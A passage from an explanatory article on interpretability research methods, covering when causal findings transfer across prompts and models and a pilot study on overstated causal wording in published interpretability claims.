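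Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of *transportability*, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting carries over to another. In the hypothetical case, suppose that longer descriptions make it harder for the model to work out the shape, but don't affect how the model turns a shape into an ending. If it infers the right shape from 70 per cent of long descriptions, and gives the right ending for 95 per cent of the shapes it infers, its accuracy should be about 0.70 × 0.95, or 67 per cent, ignoring lucky errors. A much lower score would mean that length also disrupts the choice of ending. Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether researchers can predict in this way which prompts an edit will work on.

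Extending the verdict to another model requires the further assumption that it solves the task in the same way. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. The hypothetical run 5 had the same design and training nouns as the other four but learned a coarser rule, so even a shared training recipe isn't enough to justify the assumption.

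Published claims often go further than their evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5 per cent of the claims (interval 44 to 63 per cent) could support a stronger causal reading than the methods did. A typical example is writing that a model "encodes" a property when a probe has only read it.

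The figure depends on how strictly one reads such words. Language models classified the claims with limited human checking, and their labels agreed only moderately. Excluding claims that counted only because of a conventional verb or a phrase like "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues also stress that loose wording doesn't make the underlying results wrong. For the four endings, "swapping this part of the state changed the ending of 84 per cent of the new nouns in run 1" is a safer report than "the model encodes shape here", and another researcher can check the number.
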